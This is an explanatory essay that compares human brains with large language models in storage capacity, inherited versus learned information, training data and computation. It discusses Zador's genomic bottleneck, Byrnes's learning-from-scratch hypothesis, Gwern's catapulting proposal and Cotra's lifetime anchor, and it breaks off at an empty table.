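Comparing 3.6 bits per parameter with 4.7 bits per synapse would be misleading because Morris and colleagues measured what a model could reproduce, while Bartol and colleagues counted states that an observer could distinguish under a microscope. The closest equivalent of Bartol's figure for a model is the number of bits its file uses to store each parameter, typically 16. For a brain, the equivalent of Morris's figure is the fraction of a bit per synapse that a network can retrieve.

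| Measure | Brain with 10¹⁴ synapses | Model with 1.05 × 10¹² parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable states | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits | 1.7 × 10¹³ bits | 28 |
| Retrievable information | about 10¹³ bits | 3.8 × 10¹² bits | about 3 |

On either measure, the brain's advantage is therefore smaller than the ratio of its synapses to the model's parameters, which is about 100. The second row is much less certain than the first, because its figure for the brain comes from a simple model in which each synapse stores 0.1 bit. If real synapses store 1 bit each, that row's ratio would be about 26.

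A language model's input is its training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so the raw input was about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. Text is redundant too, though much less so than vision. A good model can predict text well enough that specifying each token takes perhaps 3 bits, which reduces the total to about 4.5 × 10¹³ bits. This is still 12 times what a model the size of Mistral Large 4 could memorise at 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model of that size could not store all the text word for word.

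Knowing the capacity of such a model doesn't establish how much of it has been filled. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on more real text than they could memorise retained less about individual passages and relied more on general patterns. To get a figure for stored content comparable with Landauer's, researchers would have to test what a model can recall or recognise, and correct for what it could have guessed without seeing the material.

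## Separating what is learned from what is inherited or random

A full map of an adult brain would contain hundreds of trillions of bits, but the map alone would not show how many of them came from learning. A synapse's strength may be the result of experience, the genome, chance events while the brain was growing, or maturation that would have happened in any child.

The genome is far too small to specify every synapse, but chance, as well as experience, could supply the rest of the information. People arguing about AI often overlook chance when they conclude from the genome's size that at least 99.9% of the information in a person's synapses must come from experience.

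### How much the genome can specify

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this to the content of an old compact disc.

The brain's share must be smaller, since the genome also builds the rest of the body. According to *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, only about 1.2% of the genome, or about 9 megabytes, codes for proteins. But other DNA controls when and where cells use their genes, and some of it also helps build the brain. If a tenth of the genome affects the brain, the brain's share is 75 megabytes.

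*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the genome's capacity with the space needed to list every connection in the brain. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, not counting their strengths. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human's, is too small to list a human brain's connections. But the worm *C. elegans* has so few neurons that its genome could list all the connections between them. The genome can hold about 2 × 10⁸ bits, and a table showing which of the worm's 302 neurons connect to which takes only about 90,000 bits.

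In larger brains, the genome has to encode wiring rules instead of a list of connections. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Other rules rely on cell-surface molecules that help axons find their targets. *Constructive connectomics* suggests that dividing cells leave gradients of gene activity across the growing brain, and that axons follow these gradients. It estimates that a direct list of a mouse's connections would take about 10 terabytes, but development can produce the connections from a much shorter code.

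Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows with very different tunnels. Zador cites experiments in which pups raised by mothers of another species grew up to dig like their biological parents.

### Compressing a network into a small generator

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how much of an artificial network's ability can pass through such a bottleneck. They used a small network, the generator, to produce the weights of a larger one. Each unit in the larger network has a binary label. The generator takes the labels of two units and outputs the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces all the larger network's weights.

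The researchers first trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the generator to approximate the resulting weights. They used the generator's output as the large network's new starting point and repeated the cycle, 500 times in the first experiment. Finally, they tested a newly generated network with no training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Score before any training | Score of a fully trained network |
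|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs in ten classes | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% on either task. The network for digits has 636,010 parameters, and the generator that achieved 94% has 1,973. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so accuracy depended on where each weight went, not only on the range of values. The method also worked for networks that play video games. In one game, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played nearly as well from the start as a fully trained one.

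*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks whose units feed back to one another. The generated networks performed as well as directly trained ones, and their weights were much easier to compress.

These experiments show that a network with many weights can contain little information. Counting the digit network's parameters would overestimate the information needed to specify it by a factor of several hundred. The same may be true of a newborn's brain. Zador argues in lecture slides titled *Critique of Pure Learning* that the wiring diagram at birth is much less complex than it appears.

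As Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge, the generator is not a realistic model of development or evolution. It learns from weights that have already been trained, whereas animals cannot write what they learn into their genes. The tasks also suit compression much better than a list of unrelated facts would, so the results do not suggest that a genome could hold the particular facts a person learns.

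### What the 99.9% argument leaves out

Let C stand for the connectome, G for the genome and E for everything the person experiences. Information theory divides the bits needed to describe the connectome into three parts:

H(C) = I(C; G) + I(C; E | G) + H(C | G, E)

The information in a connectome can be divided into three parts. The first is what the genome determines. The second is what we would also learn from the animal's experience if we already knew its genome. The third comes from chance and would remain unknown even if we knew both. Maturation is not a separate part, because the genome sets its schedule and chance causes its irregularities.

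The genome's size limits only the inherited part. If H(C) is close to the estimated capacity of 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, the genome accounts for at most about 0.001% of it, and more than 99.99% comes from elsewhere, an even larger share than the usual argument claims. But the genome's size doesn't show how the rest divides between experience and chance.

Suppose a programmer creates two artificial networks, each with a billion weights, from different random seeds (the numbers that set off a computer's random number generator). Practically every weight differs between them, but neither network has seen any data or can do anything useful. At 16 bits per weight, each file contains 16 billion bits, while the program that made it is only a few kilobytes long. The 99.9% argument would therefore wrongly attribute nearly all the information in those files to training data. *Complex computation from developmental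 priors* reports that a small network with random weights recognised 10% of handwritten digits, the same as guessing, and 93% after training.

A computer can rebuild these weights exactly from the seed so, strictly speaking, the program and the seed determine them. A growing brain has no recoverable seed, because its randomness comes from the movements of molecules and cells.

Some wiring seems to form at random during development. Byrnes cites evidence that genetically identical fruit flies have different connections to their Kenyon cells, neurons that help flies learn about smells. He suspects something similar happens in the human cerebellum, where about 50 billion granule cells mix signals from many sources. A cell's location limits which sources it can reach, but he thinks it connects to a random selection of those.

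If each granule cell connects at random to 4 of 16 nearby inputs, it has 1,820 possible combinations, or about 11 bits of information. For 50 billion cells, the rough total is 5 × 10¹¹ bits, none of it learned. That is about 90 times what the genome can hold but only about 0.1% of the brain's estimated capacity, so granule cells alone could not make chance the largest of the three parts.

Evidence also suggests that synaptic strengths are not set by chance independently at each synapse. Bartol and colleagues examined pairs of synapses that joined the same axon to the same dendrite and found that the two spines were nearly identical in size. Independent random events at each synapse would have made them differ. Their shared history of signals probably made them alike, but this does not show that the history came from experience. The two neurons may have connected by chance, and a brain produces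 a lot of activity without outside input.

Nobody has measured how much of a whole brain's connectome is learned, inherited or random, but researchers could start with a small brain, such as a fly's. They could raise genetically identical flies in conditions as similar as possible and map their connectomes. Differences between those flies would mostly reflect chance. A second group, with the same genes, could then be given different experiences from the first. If flies from different groups differed more than flies from the same group, the excess would reflect experience. The method would miss some learning, because two flies can store the same lesson in different synapses.

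Until someone does this, the learned share could be large or tiny. If experience added only the billion or so bits estimated from memory tests, that would be about 0.0002% of the brain's capacity, less than the genome could contribute. That figure is probably too low, because memory tests leave out most skills, but the 99.9% argument doesn't rule it out.

### What a short program can do

*Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity”* makes the opposite error. It argues that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it, and that because an embryo has only about a gigabyte of genetic information, the brain must be far less complex than a full map of its connections would suggest. The equation shows that this would hold for a brain that grew without chance and learned nothing. But experience is also data, and random events add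 information found in neither the program nor the data.

The principle is still a useful warning that 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits is a capacity, and that the information needed to describe the connectome could be much less. A program of a few hundred characters can print a billion digits of π, which look random even though the program determines every one. Similarly, a genome of 6 × 10⁹ bits could in principle set every synapse in a brain, though not all of them independently.

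*Lost in translation* concludes more cautiously from the size of the genome that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone, without claiming that the differences are learned. Even this conclusion depends on synapses varying independently, since a short set of rules could produce the same large structure in every brain.

Some short programs work by learning. Zador's example is a rule to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. A computer can follow this rule by playing against itself, with no games from outside. If its random seed is fixed, the program determines every weight in the final network, so experience adds nothing according to the equation. Yet the network started out playing badly and improved through practice, which most people would call learning.

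Byrnes imagines a similar case, a bird that hatches able to judge a good song and practises until it can sing one. Practice may set a great many synapses even if the song contains very little information that was not already in the bird's genome. The number of bits that experience added measures how much a learner took from the world, but how much of the brain is available for learning depends on the number of synapses that learning can change, whatever their starting values.

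### Byrnes's hypothesis about learning from scratch

Byrnes's hypothesis about the second of these quantities is that more than 90% of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". He means that a region's output is at first no more useful to the animal than random output, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. He includes the cortex and striatum, which together make up about 80% of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. He excludes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he says work from birth. An earlier version of his essay gave the figure as 96%, but he lowered it after deciding that the thalamus and pallidum did not clearly belong.

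A region that learns from scratch still inherits its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast it learns. Byrnes says the cortex would still count as learning from scratch even if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places, although he doubts that it does.

If the cortex is useless at first, other regions must produce whatever a newborn does well. Byrnes cites a 2023 paper by Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argue that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth, and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. The brainstem can produce some complete behaviours without the cortex. In mice, for example, one brainstem circuit detects approaching birds and connects directly to another that makes the animal run.

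Such evidence is hard to interpret. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music, so they may be responding to anything interesting. Older babies have had time to learn, since an infant has been awake for about 4 million seconds by three months.

Byrnes also argues that the parts of the cortex that handle vision, language and movement have much the same structure, which makes sense if one type of learning algorithm runs everywhere on different inputs. His third argument is that if each granule cell combines a random set of signals, evolution cannot build in the right response to a particular cell's activity, so later neurons have to learn it.

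He is confident mainly because he has assumed the hypothesis for years and keeps finding satisfying explanations for facts about the brain. That reason is hard for anyone else to weigh. He thinks some researchers, such as the neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly, would probably agree with him, and others, such as the psychologist Steven Pinker, would not.

A commenter objected to the essay by asking why evolution would not give the cortex a head start in detecting something as common as an edge. When researchers kept young animals' eyelids closed so that they had no visual experience, some neurons in the visual cortex still responded to lines at particular angles. The connections between layers of the cortex are also far from random.

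The result is consistent with the hypothesis, because Byrnes allows for learning before birth. He suggests that the cortex may learn from waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina before an animal can see. But if these waves are similar in every animal, every animal will learn much the same thing. The cortex would then have learned to detect edges from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, without any information from the outside world.

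The commenter also doubted that anyone could say when a brain's starting state ends, since growth and learning overlap. Byrnes asked instead whether a computer program that did what the cortex does, for the same reasons, might look like an algorithm that learns from scratch. The commenter agreed that it might.

Zador puts more weight on inheritance. He points out that monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer faces when they first see them, and that a map of space appears in a rat pup's hippocampus the first time it explores outside the nest. In his view, learning adds particular faces and places to an inherited scaffold. Byrnes could attribute the monkeys' preference to the brainstem and the rats' map to a fast learning algorithm. He complains that Zador's paper treats the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex and brainstem may differ greatly in how much they learn.

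Even if Byrnes is right, his 90% is a share of volume, not information. In his account, the random connections to granule cells act like a layer of fixed weights, and learning happens in the connections after them. So a region can learn from scratch and still contain many synapses that experience never set.

### Where the most specialised neurons are

Catalogues of cell types offer a way to check this division of the brain. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* reports that the deep regions Byrnes excludes have the greatest variety of cell types, although the cortex and cerebellum contain far more neurons.

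In the preprint *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), Fei Chen and Evan Macosko explain this pattern with a division close to Byrnes's. They argue that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus grow by repeating a few kinds of unit, much as engineers enlarge an artificial network by adding more of the same layers. This could explain how the cortex doubled in size after humans and chimpanzees diverged, without many new types of neuron. The hypothalamus and brainstem gain new types because each inherited behaviour needs its own circuit. Swallowing, for example, requires precise timing across dozens of muscles and coordination with breathing.

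If they are right, a disproportionate share of the genome's limited information specifies small, deep regions, and the large regions that store most learned content need relatively little of it per neuron. But a count of cell types does not show how many synapses experience has set. A repetitive region could contain a great deal of learned structure or many random connections.

Cell types are also not purely inherited. A study described by the NOMIS Foundation's *Scientists complete first drafts of developing mammalian brain cell atlases* found that new types keep forming well into a mouse's youth, especially around the time its eyes open. The Transmitter's *Constellation of studies charts brain development, offers dramatic revision* reports that some neurons in the cortex diversify after birth, while their counterparts in the hypothalamus diversify before birth. But *Sensory input, sex and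 function shape hypothalamic cell type development* (Kaplan, Logeman and colleagues, 2025) found that sensory input affects how cell types develop even in the hypothalamus.

### Lifetime changes that are not learning

The loss of synapses during childhood is the largest visible change in the connectome after infancy. If a child starts with 10¹⁵ synapses and loses half, the choice of which to keep could store up to about 10¹⁵ bits, or one per original synapse, but only if experience decided the fate of each synapse independently. If synapses disappeared at random on a fixed schedule, the loss would store nothing the child had learned, though the adult would have the same number left.

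Hormones can also change the brain without teaching it anything about the world. Chen and Macosko note that puberty and changes in body fat both alter the strength of innate drives. Puberty happens regardless of what a person has studied or practised. Ageing similarly changes gene activity in mice, in neurons of the hypothalamus that regulate energy use. When ageing damages synapses that hold a memory, the connectome changes, but the animal loses knowledge.

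Some changes depend on an animal's experience but record very little of it. A rat that repeatedly runs dangerously short of salt develops a lasting increase in its appetite for salt. The circuit behind this change may need to store only one number, like the counter that tracks won fights.

The superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem that turns the eyes towards a sight or sound, is a slightly more complex case. It has separate maps for vision, hearing and eye movements, and it can realign them when an animal wears prisms that shift what it sees. Byrnes guesses that this might take as few as eight adjustable numbers. At 10 bits per number, a thousand circuits of that size would hold 80,000 bits, a fifth of what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate for the forms of the words an English speaker knows.

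## Comparing human learning with AI training in size, data and computation

A large language model has about a hundredth as many parameters as a brain has synapses. It trains on at least ten thousand times as many words as a person encounters by adulthood, and the largest training runs may use hundreds of times as much computation as a brain performs in 30 years. People draw a different conclusion about AI from each of these ratios, but only the conclusion drawn from size depends much on where the brain stores what it learns.

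### Why a smaller model knows more facts

Hinton reasoned that a brain has about 100 times as many connections as a large model, that each connection is worth about one parameter, and that the model still stores far more facts. He concluded that models probably have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

In a 2025 online discussion of an essay that raised the same puzzle, one reader suggested that the brain has far fewer than 100 trillion useful parameters, because many synapses stay close to their random starting strengths. The essay's author replied that a model's parameters also start out random, and that synapses presumably start out no worse. This answers only part of the objection, because training can adjust every parameter in a model, whereas some of the brain's random connections, perhaps including those onto granule cells in the cerebellum, may never change.

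The same reader suggested that the brain also makes poorer use of the synapses it does train. Models learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each parameter in the network contributed to an error. A synapse can respond only to signals that reach it, so a brain may adjust its connections less precisely. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much capacity the brain would lose as a result.

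The essay adds that the brain also stores information in which connections it forms and keeps. This makes the puzzle harder, because it gives the brain even more storage capacity.

All these answers are about capacity, but the number of facts a person knows also depends on how many they have come across. The essay's author asked three chatbots to estimate the totals, and they suggested a few million facts for a typical adult and a few billion for a leading model. The author warned that these were little more than guesses. Even if a model does know 1,000 times as many facts as a person, it could have learned less from each word if it was trained on 10,000 times as many words.

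Rough figures suggest that people retain more per word read than a model retains per training token, but less per synapse than a model retains per parameter. By Landauer's estimate, people retain about 2 bits per second, so someone reading four words a second retains about half a bit per word. A model with a trillion parameters can memorise about 3.6 × 10¹² bits, or at most 0.36 bits per token if it is trained on 10¹³ tokens. A person's total of a billion bits comes to 0.00001 bits per synapse, against up to 3.6 bits per parameter for the model. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Landauer's tests counted vague memories and the model's figure is an upper limit.

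Hinton was therefore right that models fit more knowledge into each connection than brains do. But a person seems to learn at least as much from each word as a model does, so the denser storage doesn't show that models have a better learning algorithm. A brain may need its extra connections to learn from so few examples.

### Gwern's proposal

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) develops this idea, suggesting that the brain is far too large for the data it receives and that its excess size lets people generalise so well. Gwern, an anonymous writer who was early to predict that larger language models would keep improving, rates the proposal "unlikely".

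Gwern starts from the same puzzle as Hinton. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has about a thousandth as many parameters as a brain has synapses, and some researchers think each synapse is worth thousands of parameters. If so, GPT-3 should know less than a hundred-thousandth of what a person knows, which Gwern finds hard to believe. He thinks a thousandth is more plausible, but then brains would seem to waste most of their capacity, unless they use it for something other than storing facts.

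Gwern's answer draws on a phenomenon called grokking. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), researchers first observed it on small tasks such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. A network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on others. At first it memorises the sums it has seen and does no better than chance on the new ones. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to get the new sums right too, because it has found a general rule.

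A technique called weight decay encourages this by constantly shrinking the network's weights. Memorising many separate answers tends to require large weights, so the shrinking favours a simpler solution. Gwern pictures memorisation as a narrow valley and the general rule as a wider one some distance away. Large adjustments to the weights can "catapult" the network out of the narrow valley. He thinks that a network with a huge number of parameters has more routes between the two.

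He therefore proposes training a model with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on only about 100 million words, chosen to be as varied as possible. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights, would repeatedly rise and fall. High rates would move the model away from its current solution and low rates would let it settle into a better one, though the training would look like a failure for a long time.

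The figure of 100 trillion comes partly from work on adversarial examples, images with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. Gwern cites a theoretical paper suggesting that image classifiers would have to be at least 100 times larger to resist such alterations, and he applies the same factor to language models of about a trillion parameters.

Gwern thinks his proposal would also explain why people forget most of their childhood, why children develop in spurts, and why some savants can memorise whole books but cannot explain a proverb. The link with savants is weak, because John von Neumann could recite pages of books and was also one of the great mathematicians of his century. Gwern therefore has to argue that von Neumann was less original than his reputation suggests. Childhood forgetting and developmental spurts could also have other explanations, such as the brain's physical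 growth.

### Is a brain too big for its data?

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion from scaling laws. The best-known scaling law, Chinchilla, implies that a developer with a fixed computing budget should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with 10¹⁴ parameters would then need 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about two million times as many words as a person is likely to encounter in a lifetime. *Chinchilla scaling already suggests the human brain is too big* makes a similar claim.

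One commenter objected that nobody knows how to convert a life into training data. If each second of experience counts as one token, a 30-year-old has had about 10⁹ tokens, but there is no obvious reason to count one token per second rather than a hundred.

The rule also applies to a different situation from a child's, because it gives the best network size for a developer who has plenty of text but limited computation. A child has limited experience and a brain that runs all day anyway, so a much larger network may be worth having. The table compares the number of parameters per word or token for several learners.

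| Learner | Parameters or synapses | Different words or tokens | Parameters per word or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 10¹² | 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| Brain, counting only words | 10¹⁴ | 10⁹ | 100,000 |
| Gwern's proposed model | 10¹⁴ | 10⁸ | 1,000,000 |

### What tests the proposal has had

Nobody has published a training run close to the size Gwern proposes. But researchers expect to run short of good text before computation, so several groups have studied how to get more from a small dataset.

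In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) used some of the same techniques. They trained a model of 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or 18 parameters per token. The learning rate rose and fell in cycles, and they saved a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. After the early cycles, each new copy also learned from the predictions of the previous copy. The final system combined the predictions of up to 128 copies.

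After 960 passes through the data in total, the system predicted new text as well as a standard model would with 12.9 times as much data. Most of this gain came from ordinary methods, since combining eight separately trained models gave a factor of about 10. The average prediction error (the loss) fell only from 3.003 to 2.987 between 256 and 960 passes, with no sudden improvement of the kind seen in grokking.

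Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how model size affects the cost of repeating data. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted their results with formulas such as

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P × R × (N/U)^κ

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens, and R is the number of extra passes through them. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The next two terms are the loss added by having too small a model and too little data, and the last is the loss added by overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training text that don't apply elsewhere. The fitted value of κ was above 1, so doubling a model's size more than doubles the loss from overfitting.

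Some of this evidence supports Gwern. Given 500 million tokens and the same amount of computation, a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes over the data predicted text better than one with 700 million parameters trained for ten. Strong weight decay also reduced the harm from overfitting by about 70%. But each extra pass did more damage than the last, and nothing suggested that further training would eventually reverse this trend. The experiments stopped at 16 passes and about 20 parameters per token, so they can't rule out a reversal in a much larger model.

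*Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the best combination of repetition, weight decay, larger models and several models working together needed about a fifth as much data as the standard approach. The researchers also trained a single model to imitate a group eight times its size, and it kept 83% of the benefit of combining models. The extra parameters therefore helped mainly during training. If brains are similar, an adult's knowledge might fit into far fewer numbers than the brain needed to learn it.

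Studies of grokking itself are less encouraging. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports experiments on a model with 12,000 parameters, repeated with at least ten random starting points for each setting. The model learned the general rule less often when weight decay was too weak or too strong. In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok* (2026), extra parameters made a small arithmetic model perform worse on new examples. With 1.7 parameters per training example, its best accuracy on new examples was 6.6%, compared with about 1% for guessing. A further experiment suggested that the type of features mattered more than their number.

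In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, software engineer Sean Goedecke mentions another disappointing result, in which a 9-billion-parameter model trained on limited data showed no large jump in ability. He expects Gwern to reply that the model was far too small and perhaps hadn't trained for long enough.

That reply would be consistent with the proposal but would make it very hard to disprove, since a full-sized run could cost billions of dollars. Gwern suggests cheaper tests. In one, researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, then train some small models the ordinary way and others his way. He predicts that the models trained his way might do worse on average but would improve faster on the hard problems as training was scaled up. If they didn't, the proposal would lose much of its support.

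The evidence so far suggests that larger networks can learn more from scarce data if something limits overfitting. It doesn't show that a network with 100,000 parameters per word would generalise as people do.

### How much less data a person needs

Mordecki (2026) estimates in *Hostages* that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood and that a leading model trains on about 10¹³, or 10,000 to 100,000 times as many. People often conclude that current training methods are much less efficient than human learning.

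Mordecki gives no source for the first estimate. Over 18 years, 10⁸ words is about 15,000 a day, or 100 minutes of speech at an ordinary pace. Reaching 10⁹ would take about 17 hours of speech a day, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end for most people, even with some reading.

This comparison favours the person, because the model learns far more than any one person knows. Its training text covers medicine, law and programming in dozens of languages, and a person would also need many more words to learn all of that. A fairer test trains a model on the same amount of language as a child receives and compares what each can do.

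BabyLM, a yearly competition to train models on up to about 100 million words, comes close to this test. Goedecke wrote in 2026 that after four years it "largely does not work", because nobody had produced a model that generalised dramatically better. But Gwern includes BabyLM among the evidence that artificial networks learn from small datasets about as well as people. Both could be right if small models learn grammar well but still reason poorly about the world.

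Gwern also cites narrow comparisons in which models seem to do as well as people or animals. For example, a language model can learn to translate a little-known language from a grammar book. But the model was trained on trillions of words before it was given the book, so the result shows only how efficiently it learns after that training.

### Can the senses make up the difference?

A child also takes in raw data by seeing, hearing and touching things. *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* estimates this input at about 159 petabytes (159 million gigabytes) over 30 years, counting ten bits a second from each of the eye's 130 million light-sensitive cells, plus the other senses. At five bytes per token, that is about 32,000 trillion tokens, thousands of times as much as a language model's training text.

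Commenters pointed out that the eye discards nearly all of this before it reaches the brain. At 10 million bits per second, excluding sleep, the optic nerve would deliver the equivalent of about 157 trillion tokens, still more than ten times the text used to train a large model.

But five bytes from the optic nerve teach a child less than a word does. Most sensory input is redundant, and Gwern notes that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens can represent an image. He adds that training models on images as well as text has not greatly changed how fast they improve with more data. Training on robot data had not helped models with other tasks either, although robots had benefited from models trained on text.

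People born blind provide a stronger test of whether the amount of sensory data explains why people need so few words. In the calculation above, vision accounts for 96% of the sensory data, so people born blind have received only about 4% as much as sighted people. If sensory data were the explanation, they should need many more words. Gwern says that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He doesn't cite a study, but the general point is hard to dispute, because many people blind from birth become fluent speakers and go on to university.

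Gwern also says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks. For deaf people, a likely reason is that many have little access to any language, spoken or signed, in their early years. If so, a large supply of visual data evidently doesn't make up for a shortage of language.

This evidence weakens the claim that the volume of sensory data closes the gap, but it doesn't show that experience of the world is unimportant. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and talks with other people about things they are both paying attention to. Such experience might make each word more informative, even if it adds few bits of data.

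### Choosing what to learn

Children can also explore and ask questions, whereas a language model in pretraining has to take whatever text comes next. In theory, choosing well can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. For example, a learner who chooses each question based on the previous answers can find a secret number between 1 and 1,024 with ten questions like "Is it above 512?" A learner who can only watch others guess at random may need hundreds of examples.

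Gwern accepts that this could in principle explain the whole gap, but doubts that children choose so well. They watch the same video hundreds of times and often seem to explore a new game at random. As a child, he spent weeks making a character in a computer game jump into a pit because he liked the sound.

These examples are not conclusive. A child who watches a video repeatedly may notice something different each time, and Gwern himself thinks a model might benefit from several passes over a small dataset. Adults also choose some of what a child learns from, by naming what the child is looking at or correcting a mistake. A better test would compare models that can choose their own examples with models that get the same number at random, and see whether choosing reduces the number of examples needed by a factor approaching 10,000.

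### Replay and sleep

The hippocampus replays recent experience, including during sleep, so a brain may learn from one event many times. The closest equivalent in AI is training a model on the same data repeatedly. Gwern also cites a theory, associated with the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, that synapses grow stronger during the day and the brain scales them all down during sleep. This scaling would act rather like weight decay.

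Experiments with small datasets suggest how much data these processes could save. Mandal and colleagues needed about 13 times less data when they used 960 passes, a changing learning rate, weight decay and many combined copies of the model. If the same saving applied to a large model, 10¹³ tokens would fall to about 8 × 10¹¹, which is still 800 to 8,000 times what a person encounters. A brain may replay its experience more effectively, but repetition as researchers currently understand it closes only a small part of the gap.

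### A better start or a better learning rule

An infant may need fewer examples because its brain starts with useful structure. In image recognition, for example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere after learning it in one corner. A network without this structure has to learn the pattern separately for each position, which takes more examples. A few lines of code can describe the convolutional design, so the small size of the genome does not rule out similar structure in the brain.

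One participant in the discussion of sensory data proposed counting all of evolution as part of a person's training. Byrnes replied that evolution is more like a search for a good design and good settings for the learning algorithm. On that view, evolution's "data" shouldn't be added to the count of words a person learns from, but evolution could still be why a person needs so few.

Gwern is sceptical that human brains have an unusually good design. He points out that a human brain looks much like an enlarged version of another primate's, and that geneticists have not found major mutations that would account for human intelligence. This is evidence against a mechanism unique to humans, but not against one that all primates, or all mammals, share.

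The brain may also use a better learning rule than backpropagation. Gwern objects that researchers have proposed many rules that real neurons could follow, and none has clearly outperformed backpropagation. But neuroscientists don't yet know which rule the brain uses, and it may be one that nobody has proposed.

Of these explanations, a good starting design and a better learning rule seem most able to account for a factor of thousands, because both change how much a learner gains from each example. Nobody has shown that either one explains the gap. But the gap is real, and wherever the brain stores what it learns, the gap means that a system can learn language and general reasoning from far less text than current models use.

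### Computation and the lifetime anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when AI might transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated in several ways how much computation it would take to train such an AI. One method, the lifetime anchor, assumed that training might take about as much computation as a human brain performs while a child grows up.

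A brain might perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, for example if each of its 10¹⁴ synapses passes on one signal per second and each signal takes ten operations to simulate. At that rate, it would perform 10²⁴ operations in 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years. The number of synapses, their signaling rate and the number of operations per signal are not known precisely.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, according to a standard rule that Lovelace and colleagues also use. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly a third of the lifetime anchor. Later models soon passed the anchor. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 times the anchor, to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

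AI did not transform the world when developers passed 10²⁴ operations, so the simplest version of the forecast, that this much computation would be enough with the methods available, was wrong. Cotra had expected this estimate to be too low, and gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her overall forecast.

The 500-fold difference in computation doesn't measure how much more efficiently a brain learns than Grok 4. The two didn't learn the same things, and much of the model's computation went into knowledge that no individual has. Developers also choose how much computation to use based on their budgets and competitors, so the size of a training run doesn't show the minimum needed to reach a given ability. Finally, a child starts with a brain designed by evolution, and the anchor leaves out the computation that went into that design.

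The overshoot is also weak evidence of what a different algorithm could do. Byrnes has considered the case where researchers work out the brain's learning algorithm and run it on a computer. The lifetime anchor would then be a natural estimate of the computation needed for training, however much language models had used in the meantime.

Grok 4's training may not even have used more computation than a human lifetime. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. A lifetime would then take 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ operations, 200 to 2,000 times as many as Grok 4's training. They are also very uncertain how much computation human-level AI will need, giving an 80% chance that the amount will be within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction.

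The comparison can show that a particular forecast was wrong, but not whether today's models have used more or less computation than a person. The answer depends on how many operations it takes to reproduce what a neuron does, which is a different question from where the neuron stores what it has learned.

### How the verdicts depend on where learning is stored

The table repeats the three comparisons under different assumptions about storage. In the second column of results, each neuron has ten learned settings. In the last, each neuron also stores a million bits in molecules, as it could if DNA methylation recorded memories.

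| Argument | Learning in synapses only | Synapses plus per-neuron settings | Large intracellular store |
|---|---|---|---|
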